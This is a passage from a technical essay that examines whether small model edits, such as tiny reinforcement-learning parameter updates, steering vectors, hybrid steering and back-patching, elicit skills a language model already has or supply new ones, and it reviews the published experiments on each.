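Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training pushes the model to fit every detail of a solution's wording, whereas a reward depends only on what matters for the answer.

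An edit of 13 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains at most 208 bits, and the useful content may be much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If the same rate applied to such a small edit, 13 parameters would store about 26 bits.

Finding those 208 bits took much more information than they contain. The training ran through about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem, so the model received up to 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards, each worth at most one bit. The experimenters also tried seven learning rates and kept the best for each size of edit, averaging over three random seeds. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) make use of this gap between the information used in training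 and the information in the final edit. They first train a larger edit without tight limits on its size, then train a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny edits kept 84–97% of the larger ones' performance.

What the final edit can hold still matters for premise 1, because an edit can't supply more than it holds. Spread over 7,500 problems, 208 bits is less than 0.03 bits per problem, so the edit can't be an answer key. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. If C is the size of the edit in bits and m is the number of training problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems falls short of training accuracy by at most about:

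√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

This form of the bound assumes that training accuracy is measured with many sampled attempts per problem. For C = 208, m = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10 percentage points. For an edit with a million 16-bit parameters, it is far more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound holds only if the starting model is independent of the training problems, but Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before.

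The starting score of 76% deserves more suspicion than the 13 parameters do. Morris and colleagues also ran an experiment that trained on harder problems, with a different prompt format. The baseline for the same untrained model in that experiment is 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 trained parameters raised it to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the original experiment may therefore come from things like answer format, which a different prompt could have fixed. The harder benchmarks in the second experiment show larger gains:

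| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered, on average, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the model already stores the knowledge and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. If so, the edit gets the model to write out more of its reasoning, which is close to ordinary elicitation. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models responded less, barely improving with fewer than five trained parameters.

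### Whether few bits prove elicitation

Donoway and colleagues give a good reason to think that an edit of a few bits often, though not necessarily always, elicits a skill the model already has. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already give all three kinds of reply, and one example shows it which kind the user wants. If a model assigns equal probability to eight candidate procedures, an example that fits only one of them removes 3 bits of uncertainty.

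EDL measures the information that this selection adds. If only one of m equally likely procedures predicts the observed answer, the model gave that answer a probability of 1/m, so its loss was log₂ m bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the selection can add less information, log₂ k bits for k possible answers, when there are many more procedures than answers. But they assume both that exactly one procedure predicts the observed answer and that the same number of procedures predict each answer, which is possible only if m = k.

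However, selecting a combination nobody has tried also takes few bits. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills, each of which could take another's output as its input. There are a million ordered pairs of the form g(f(x)), and naming one takes about 20 bits. In the same notation, 208 bits are enough to write out a chain of 20 skills. A melody of 20 notes on an 88-key piano takes about 129 bits, ignoring rhythm. Few people would say that the melody was already in the piano just because the piano can play every note.

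A low bit count is therefore strong evidence for one half of premise 1, that the edit supplied no large body of knowledge, but weak evidence for the other half, that it supplied no procedure. A list of which skills to use in which order is a procedure, and it can be very short. Donoway and colleagues call it elicitation when a model already knows a task's components and gets better at using them. That usage is reasonable, but it settles the disputed case by definition.

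An edit with a low bit count can still be hard to find. Trying a million pairs of skills is feasible if there is a quick way to check the results, but a 208-bit edit has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, about 4 × 10⁶², which is too many to try. Training finds a good setting only because some settings are partly right and the rewards guide the search towards better ones.

The same small intervention can also affect models very differently. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from another model, DeepSeek R1, brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The larger model must have supplied something that the smaller ones didn't. But Morris and colleagues improved the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics with 13 parameters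 and a different training method, so that model may also have had something to elicit.

A better test would control which skills the model has. An experimenter could teach one model f and g separately, never together, teach another model only f, and then measure how much information each model needs to learn g(f(x)). If the model with both skills needs about as many bits as it takes to specify that pair of skills, the edit is probably only choosing among things the model can already do. If it needs nearly as many bits as the model that never learned g, knowing both skills did little to prepare it to combine them, and the training had to supply the connection.

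## Combining skills with steering vectors

Researchers have combined skills by adding vectors to a model's activations, and some of the edited models did tasks that the unedited model had failed. Whether these cases support premise 2, that the unedited model doesn't do the task when asked, depends on how the experimenters asked. Baseline access is what the unedited model can already do with worked examples, written-out reasoning or repeated sampling (such as taking the most common of fifty answers). If the unedited model can already combine the skills in these ways, an edit that produces the combination may be convenient but is poor evidence of a new capability.

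### Four ways to recombine skills

An edit can select one of a model's skills. For example, a function vector for antonyms makes a model reply to "hot" with "cold". An edit can also make a model apply two skills to the same words, such as when it answers a question in rhyming French. It could also make the model use skills on successive stretches of text, first breaking a problem into parts, then calculating, then checking. Or it could make the model chain two skills, so that the second takes the first's output as its input, as in g(f(x)).

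A model that writes out its work can chain skills by using them in the right order. Chaining them within a single forward pass is harder, because the model has to compute the intermediate result before the layers that need it.

### Why a sum can't specify an order

Suppose an experimenter has one vector, v, that makes a model double numbers and another, w, that makes it add one. She wants the model to double 3 and then add one, which gives 7, so she adds both vectors at the same layer:

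h becomes h + v + w

Her colleague wants the model to add one first and then double, which gives 8, so he adds w + v. Because w + v = v + w, they have made the same edit and will get the same answer, so at least one of them will not get the result they wanted.

Order matters for only some pairs of skills. Finding a word's opposite and translating it into French give the same result in either order: "hot" becomes "cold" and then "froid", or "chaud" and then "froid". For the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", only one order makes sense, because songs don't have spouses. Adding the two skills' vectors might work there if the model applies each skill to whatever it fits. This wouldn't help with "mother of" and "spouse of", because both orders make sense but give different answers. The mother of a woman's spouse is her mother-in-law, and the spouse of her mother is usually her father.

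The experimenter can get around the problem by adding v at layer 5 and w at layer 15. The layers in between transform the effect of v before w is added, so swapping the two vectors generally changes the result. She could also train a single new vector on the combined task. Either way, she has specified the order of the skills in the edit. For two skills, the order is only one bit of selection information, but a plain sum of the vectors doesn't contain it.

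Pairs of skills whose order doesn't matter are also weak tests of chaining. Asked for the French word for the opposite of "hot", a model could run both skills at once and reach "froid" without ever representing "cold" or "chaud". But a model that hasn't memorised the answer could hardly get from the song "Imagine" to its singer's wife, Yoko Ono, without going through John Lennon.

### Function-vector algebra

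Todd and colleagues tried adding function vectors in 2023, using tasks about lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the right answer is Italy for First-Copy, Rome for First-Capital, France for Last-Copy and Paris for Last-Capital. They extracted vectors for the first three tasks from worked examples, and calculated the fourth:

Last-Capital = First-Capital + Last-Copy − First-Copy

This should work if each vector is the sum of one part that selects an item and another that determines what to do with it. The right-hand side is then (first + capital) + (last + copy) − (first + copy), which simplifies to last + capital.

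They tested eight such combinations on GPT-J, always using the last item in the list:

| Task on the last item | Ten worked examples | Vector extracted from that task | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
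| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The calculated vector beat ten worked examples on capitals, first letters and companies, though the lead on companies is small given that both scores have an uncertainty of about 3 points. The vector did worse on the other five tasks, by varying amounts. GPT-J formed plurals and past tenses correctly about 90% of the time with examples but only 29% with the calculated vector, and its accuracy on French translation fell to 6%.

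For the three successful tasks, premise 2 is true if "when asked" means "when shown ten examples". The comparison is fairer than in Todd and colleagues' main experiments because here they scored every item, including those that GPT-J got wrong with examples. But they didn't test the rest of baseline access. GPT-J might well have named more capitals if a prompt had made it write "France" first.

These tasks also don't require the vector to specify which step comes first, because finding the capital of the last country gives the same answer as finding all the capitals and taking the last one. Todd and colleagues suggest that the model may use separate, complementary mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it, which would explain why some of the vector sums worked.

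### Adding vectors for opposites and translation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, trained their vectors instead of extracting them. For each task, they used ten input-output pairs, such as "hello" and "bonjour". They searched for the vector that, when added at layer 4, made Llama3-8B most likely to produce the right outputs. They also penalised large entries, because a vector of 4,096 numbers can easily overfit ten examples.

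They then added the vector for antonyms to the vector for French translation, and tested whether the model gave the French for a word's opposite. They did the same with German and with synonyms. For comparison, they trained new vectors on ten examples of each combined task. These are the shares of answers that matched the expected word exactly:

| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
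|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32% | 55% |
| German antonym | 24% | 55% |
| French synonym | 64% | 77% |
| German synonym | 60% | 78% |

The synonym scores are suspiciously high. The model was right 35% of the time with the synonym vector alone and 80% with the French vector alone. If it used one skill after the other with independent errors, we would expect it to score about 28%, not the observed 64%. One explanation is that a word and its synonym often have the same French translation, so the model could get the right answer by translating the original word and ignoring the synonym task.

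Antonyms don't allow this shortcut, since translating "hot" without reversing its meaning gives "chaud", which also means "hot". The same calculation predicts 41% for French antonyms and 32% for German ones, and the summed vectors reached 32% and 24%. This is reasonably good evidence that both vectors took effect, and neither was made using examples of the combined task. It is weaker evidence of chaining, because the model could look for a word that is both French and opposite in meaning without applying one skill to the result of the other.

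Nguyen and colleagues didn't test prompting on the combined tasks, so we don't know whether prompting alone would have been enough. Their single-task baselines look too weak to settle the question. With ten examples, Llama3-8B scored 0% for exact French translations, although the older and smaller GPT-J scored 45% on the harder task of translating the last word in a list. The prompt format or the scoring most likely lowered Llama's score.

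### When two edits interfere

When a sum fails, the two edits may be disrupting each other. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this for changes to a model's weights. They fine-tuned copies of a model on separate tasks, such as code, mathematics and safe replies, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's. Adding two of these differences to the original weights produces a merged model.

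A model gives each possible next token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. If changes a and b don't interact, the merged model's score for each token should be:

score with a + score with b − score with neither

They compared the merged model's probabilities with this prediction and divided the difference by how far the merged model's probabilities had moved from the original model's. A ratio of zero means the two changes simply add together.

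In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ratio depended on the prompt as well as on the pair of tasks. It was 6.0 percentage points higher for code and safety than for code and mathematics when the prompts were about code, but only 0.1 points higher when they were about mathematics. On a public set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 points when the experimenters put the same prompts into the template they had used for fine-tuning. They predicted that a chat template not used in fine-tuning would also reduce the difference, but it rose to 12.5 points.

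Related tasks interacted more. The interaction ratio was 2.5% for code and mathematics and 8.5% for code and safety, compared with an average of about 0.4% for the code change and a random change of the same size. Before training on two new tasks, the researchers predicted which pairs involving them would interact more strongly, and got all eight comparisons right. Simple measurements of the weights didn't predict the interactions.

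This study examined weights and next-token probabilities, so it applies to steering vectors only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to test sums of vectors in more than one format. Nguyen and colleagues tested their sums in the same format used to train the vectors, which could have hidden some interference.

However, interaction isn't always harmful, and chaining requires it. Suppose the doubling vector makes a model favour 6 after seeing 3, and the vector for adding one makes it favour 4. If the two sets of scores added up, the model would favour 6 and 4. A model that chained the skills would answer 7, and this departure from addition would give it a high ratio. Zhu and colleagues measured how far merged models departed from addition, but not whether they did anything beyond baseline access.

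### Steering at moments chosen by a second model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to control the order in which a model uses its skills. They asked what a base model, trained only to predict text, learns when further training turns it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They suspected that the base model can already perform the individual steps, such as calculating or checking a result, and that further training teaches it when to use them.

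They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from models answering general knowledge questions, and averaged the model's activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a mixture of a few recurring directions, and limited it to between 5 and 15 directions per model. Another language model examined sentences that strongly activated each direction and gave it a name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps". For one model, a person labelled the 15 directions without seeing these names, and agreed fully or partly on 14.

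Next they trained a steering vector for each category. They ran the base model on solutions written by the reasoning model and found the tokens where the base model would have written something else. The sparse autoencoder assigned each of these tokens to a category. They then trained that category's vector, and a small network that sets how strongly to add it, to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

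To solve a new problem, both models predict each next token. If they agree, the base model writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model writes a token with that category's vector added. Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid. They report the share of the gap that it recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

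For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of a set of competition problems, its reasoning version solved 95.8%, and the hybrid solved 81.8%. The hybrid therefore closed about 60% of the 34.7-point gap between the two models.

They tested nine pairs of models. In four, the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning. Four others came from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. Besides the word problems of GSM8K, they used two separate samples of competition mathematics:

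| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K recovery | MATH500 recovery | Hendrycks-MATH recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B (reinforcement) | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B (reinforcement) | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B (reinforcement) | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B (reinforcement) | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
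| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B (distilled) | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B (distilled) | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B (distilled) | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (both) | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

Recovery averaged about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, which matches the average of their table if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation also teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the figure for distillation could instead be low because they failed to find good vectors.

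Recovery also differed between small and large models, which the 76% figure doesn't show. On competition mathematics, the hybrids recovered 83–107% of the gap for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 49–60% for the two largest. For the smallest model, the gap between the base and reasoning versions was only about 10 points.

### Whether the timing gives the answer away

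The hybrid has a second, better model running beside it that chooses when to steer and which vector to use, so that model may be supplying information the base model lacked. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the hybrid steers only 5–12% of tokens for the pairs with high recovery. They argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, can't carry enough information to produce the right answers by manipulating tokens.

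The numbers don't support this reply as it stands. A 500-token solution might have 40 steered tokens, each with one of ten equally likely vectors. Specifying which tokens are steered takes about 197 bits, and specifying their vectors takes another 133. The total of 330 bits is an upper limit, since much of the timing may be predictable from the text. But an answer that is a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits, so the steering signal has more than enough capacity to carry it.

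A signal can be large enough to encode the answer without containing it. A teacher could watch a student solve a problem and, whenever he is about to write something she wouldn't, tap his desk and hold up one of ten cards, such as "calculate" or "break it into parts". The student would still do all the calculations himself, but he would learn from her taps where he is going wrong, and she can solve the problem.

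Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500:

| Change to the method | 1.5B and 32B recovery |
|---|---|
| Random category at the chosen tokens | 20–28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
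| Steering at random tokens | −8% and 28% |

These results show that the vectors, the choice of category and the timing all matter. Random vectors made the models worse than no steering, so the timing signal isn't enough on its own. But every control either used the second model or replaced its choices with noise, so none tested whether the base model could choose when to steer by itself.

The distilled pairs answer the objection better. They also had a strong reasoning model choosing the timing and category, and they steered a larger share of tokens, yet they recovered much less. If the second model were just passing on answers through its timing, distilled models should have been able to do the same. This isn't conclusive, because their vectors also fitted the training text less well, and poor vectors could limit recovery even if the timing carried useful information.

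The vectors also contain information from the reasoning model, since training fitted them to its tokens. The edit is also larger than "5 to 15 vectors" suggests. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 15 vectors contain about 23,000 numbers, but the first layer of the network that sets their strength has about 786,000 weights.

So premise 1 looks false of the hybrid as a whole. Knowing when to calculate and when to check is part of knowing how to solve a problem, and in the hybrid this knowledge comes from outside the base model at every step. This is compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion, since they think timing is what the base model lacks.

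### What worked examples already achieve

Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model only an instruction to answer the question, followed by the question, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. But such a minimal prompt makes premise 2 easy to satisfy. With this prompt, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the prompt kept the larger model from performing as well as it could.

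The developers' own *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores for the same base models with four worked examples in the prompt:

| Base model | Minimal prompt | Four worked examples | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.5% | 92.9% | 95.5% | 97.2% |

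Four examples close about three-quarters of the gap on average, and the hybrids close 84%. The two sets of scores come from different graders and settings, so small differences between them mean little. Still, most of the hybrids' gain on GSM8K seems to lie within baseline access.

The evidence from competition mathematics is less clear. With four examples, the developers report 49.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 57.7% for the 32-billion one. Both scores are lower than the 63.9% and 61.1% that Venhoff and colleagues got with the minimal prompt, so the two tests evidently differ in their questions or grading. The hybrids reached 75.7% and 81.8%. That may well be more than worked examples could achieve, but nobody has compared the hybrids with worked examples or repeated sampling on the same questions, so premise 2 remains untested for competition mathematics.

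One of these harder problems asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| under certain constraints. The unedited 32-billion-parameter model got it wrong. The hybrid first answered 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried specific values until it reached the correct answer, 17. It used six kinds of steering vector. This is a good example of ordering skills over time, but the intermediate results were all in the text, so the model didn't have to chain steps within a single forward pass.

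### Constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The timing may not need to come from a second model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector at the end of every layer and kept the model's weights frozen. The same vectors apply at every token of every problem. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each problem several times and got a reward whenever the correct answer appeared in a box.

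Vectors trained on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for training all its weights. They raised the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full training. Vectors trained on MATH, a set of harder problems, brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 51.4% on that set, compared with 44.5% for full training. Where the vectors fell short of full training on GSM8K, small weight changes whose effect varies with the input usually closed much of the gap.

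The rise from 0.6% to 73.8% exaggerates the vectors' effect. The starting score is so low mainly because an answer outside a box counts as wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K with Venhoff and colleagues' minimal prompt, and 68.5% with four worked examples. The score with the vectors is only about 5 points above the four-example score, and the test conditions differed. A weak baseline also made the gain from the 13-parameter edit of a larger Qwen model look much bigger.

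Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the reasoning skills, but they reach this conclusion by assuming that a steering vector "can only amplify features that the original network already contains". That assumption is very close to premise 1, so their experiment can't also be evidence for that premise. The vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B contain about 43,000 trained numbers, which is more than enough to store a short procedure.

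The comparison with the hybrid is more informative. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K with constant vectors, and 68.1% in the hybrid, where a reasoning model chose the timing. Differences in scoring could account for the lead, and Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training problems. But a constant vector contains no schedule of steps, so the model must have ordered and timed the steps itself once the vectors had, in effect, put it into a particular way of working.

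*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examined what such vectors do by training one layer's vector at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer processes the change, so this vector can only make some tokens more likely than others. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To".

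They then added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the unedited model. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain, so the unedited model could already produce most of the last-layer vector's effect with a prompt change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. But when the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector.

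Vectors at other layers worked differently. In the Qwen model, the second-to-last-layer vector acted largely through the final multilayer perceptron and made words such as "calculations" more likely where the model might have written "solution". It produced a larger gain than the last-layer vector, but nobody has tested whether a prompt could reproduce the extra gain.

The vectors also worked in some related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version of that model worse. So some of what the vectors do depends on mechanisms that closely related models share, as we would expect if the vectors mostly activate existing skills.

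A later method, from *Label-free steering* (2026), removes the correct answers from training as well. The model attempts each problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. Training adjusts about 100,000 numbers in the added vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Without an answer key or a second model, it is much harder to argue that the edit supplied the answers. But taking the most common of several answers is part of baseline access, so an edit trained this way should have to beat the unedited model's majority vote, not just its first attempt.

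## Feeding a model's own activations back through its layers

Steering vectors add numbers that an experimenter has computed or trained beforehand, while in rerouting the experimenter chooses only the route that the model's own activations take through its layers. If premise 1 is true of any edit that improves a model, it should be true of rerouting.

The two main versions of this method are back-patching, which sends a single token's activation back to an earlier layer, and layer duplication, which runs a block of layers twice for every token of every prompt.

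### Where the two facts appear

Biran and colleagues studied why a model that knows two facts can fail to combine them. They wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tracked the answers inside six models. To read an activation, they copied it into a second prompt that gets the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation encodes Lennon in a form the model can use.

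They read the model's activations at two tokens of each question. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these are the end of "Imagine" (the subject token) and "is" (the last token). On questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the first answer (Lennon) became readable at the subject token around layer 8 on average, and the final answer (Ono) at the last token around layer 17. Information passed between the two tokens mostly in the middle layers. So the model seems to look up the performer early, send the result to the end of the question, and look up the spouse there.

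This order fits the idea that models fail when they identify Lennon at too late a layer to look up his spouse, but the evidence for this delay is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first answer appeared at layer 11.9 on failed questions and 8.9 on successful ones. Four of the six models showed such a delay, but in the other two, the first answer appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

Biran and colleagues could also read the correct final answer from the last token in 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The reading method may have produced some of these answers itself, since it also reroutes the activation through further layers. But in other cases the model may have found Yoko Ono and still output something else, and lateness wouldn't explain those errors.

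### Repairing failed questions by back-patching

For the main test, Biran and colleagues used questions where a model knew both facts but failed the joint question. They back-patched either the subject token or the last token, and counted a question as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer:

| Model | Layers | Possible layer pairs | Failed questions tested | Repaired at subject token | Repaired at last token |
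|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The 32–66% range counts a question as correct if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer, so it isn't the accuracy of an edited model. Someone who didn't know the answer would have hundreds of edited outputs for each question and no way to tell which was right. Here the answer key determined which output counted, so the choice of layers can supply part of the answer, contrary to premise 1. By the same rule, back-patching "kept" 100% of the answers the models already had right, which means only that at least one pair of layers left each answer intact.

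Luck could account for a large share of the repairs, because the search tries hundreds of layer pairs. If LLaMA 3 8B's 496 pairs were independent, about a 0.13% chance of a right answer from each would be enough to repair 47% of questions. Real pairs overlap, so the chance would have to be higher, but almost any disturbance might still produce the right answer that often, since the model already stores the identity of Lennon's wife and the question mentions a spouse.

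A fair comparison would give other methods as many tries. An experimenter could insert activations from unrelated prompts at the same layers, add random vectors of the same size, or sample 496 answers from the unedited model and count the question as solved if any answer is right. Biran and colleagues report none of these comparisons. They also don't report searching for a layer pair that produces a chosen wrong answer.

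The pattern of successes gives some evidence against pure luck. At the subject token of LLaMA 2 13B, successful edits mostly copied activations from fairly low layers, where the model identifies the performer. At the last token, they mostly copied from high layers to low ones. A random disturbance might produce much the same pattern at the last token, because an activation from near the top probably differs most from what a low layer normally receives, and a change near the bottom has more layers in which to alter the answer. The pattern at the subject token is harder to explain this way, so it is stronger evidence.

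The most useful test would be to choose one pair of layers using half the questions and apply it to the other half. Biran and colleagues leave choosing the layers in advance to future work, and say back-patching isn't currently a practical way to get answers. Until a fixed pair of layers passes such a test, we can't say that back-patching is as reliable as premise 3 requires.

### Asking the two questions in turn

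Biran and colleagues also say that written-out reasoning would probably be far more effective than back-patching for getting the right answers. They didn't test this, but their choice of questions makes it almost certain. For every failed question in the test, the model can answer each step separately. If the question asks for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, for example, the model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. A user who asks for the first step and copies the answer into the second will therefore get all of these questions right. Back-patching got at most two-thirds of them right, even when the answer key was used to choose the layers.

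Premise 2 is therefore false for these questions if "when asked" allows two prompts. It is true only if the model must answer immediately, without writing anything down. A user who splits the question does help the model by choosing where to split it and which half to ask first, but a model that can write its own intermediate answer may not need that help.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) directly compared rerouting with written-out reasoning in *Patchscopes*, which introduced the reading method. They tested Vicuna 13B on questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Of 1,104 questions, they kept the 46 where the model got both facts right separately. They first ran the model on just the phrase "the company that created Visual Basic Script". They then copied the activation of the phrase's last token into the end of "The current CEO of", so that the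 second lookup could begin from the result of the first.

The edit succeeded on 50% of the questions, compared with 20% for the unedited model and 36% for the model prompted to think step by step. But an edit counted as successful if any combination of source and target layer worked, which allows up to 1,600 tries in a 40-layer model, while each prompt was tried only once. With the step-by-step prompt, the model also had only 20 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, barely enough to name Microsoft and then its chief executive in full sentences.

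The sample is also small. The edit solved 23 of 46 questions, so its lead of 14 percentage points over step-by-step prompting could easily be chance. The score reported for that prompt, 35.71%, isn't possible with 46 questions (16 right would be 34.78%, and 17 would be 36.96%), so the two scores apparently cover different sets of questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, not as a rival to written-out reasoning. They also note that they used their knowledge of how each question was built to choose where to copy activations from and to. This gave the edit the same help that a user provides by splitting the question in two.

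### Does back-patching give the model a second lookup?

Biran and colleagues propose that back-patching lets early layers look up the second fact. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models look up facts one after another. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops. If a model follows the chain in order, the answer to the first hop should become readable before the final answer.

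On two-hop questions, the first intermediate answer became readable before the final answer, on average. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4.2, while the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject token only around layer 5.6. The final answer came strictly earlier in 70% of the 116 four-hop questions where both answers were readable, compared with 37% of 258 two-hop questions. GPT-J didn't show this reversal on four-hop questions, where the final answer became readable around layer 9.5 and the first intermediate answer around layer 5.4, on average. Readings from such early layers are also noisy, since a model that is rambling may name a common country or city that happens to be the answer. Filtering for this made the reversal in Llama 3 smaller but didn't eliminate it.

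Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant one. On this account, back-patching strengthens a recall that was too weak. The activation from a later layer already leans towards Yoko Ono, and putting it into an earlier layer makes the model more likely to recall her. They argue that back-patching fits this account, but they didn't rerun it to test this.

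The edit gets the model to chain two skills only if it leads to a second lookup, one that takes Lennon as its input and returns his spouse, as g(f(x)) requires. Strengthening a faint association between the whole question and Ono would be more like giving the model a hint. Checking whether the copied activation already contains Ono before the edit could help distinguish the two. If repairs succeed just as often when it contains only Lennon, the model must be doing the second lookup after the edit. Biran and colleagues link the high layers that worked at the last token to the stage where the model resolves the second fact, which fits a strengthened association better. The lower layers that worked at the subject token are more consistent with a second lookup.

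A third account attributes the problem to competition between answers. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold, but the model might stop at Mozart's mother, Maria, or skip a step and name Mozart's own wife, Constanze. On 568 questions about people, LLaMA 2 7B favoured the correct person 52% of the time, the intermediate person 42% and the person reached by skipping a step 5%.

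They traced the intermediate answers to the word "mother", where the high layers strongly encode Maria. This information reaches the last token at layer 28, leaving only a few layers to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers raise the score for Leopold, but the same information raises the score for Maria more. This partly agrees with the idea that the first answer comes too late. It also means that an edit could correct the final answer just by lowering the score for Maria, without a second lookup. A random disturbance might occasionally do the same, which is another reason to want the missing controls.

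Some models have more failures to repair than others. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that when Llama 3 8B had learned every fact involved, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. For the older GPT-J, the figures were 44% and 19%. All the models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do without writing out intermediate steps. If a model can combine two facts in one forward pass without help, premise 2 is false for those questions even before any edit.

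### Back attention

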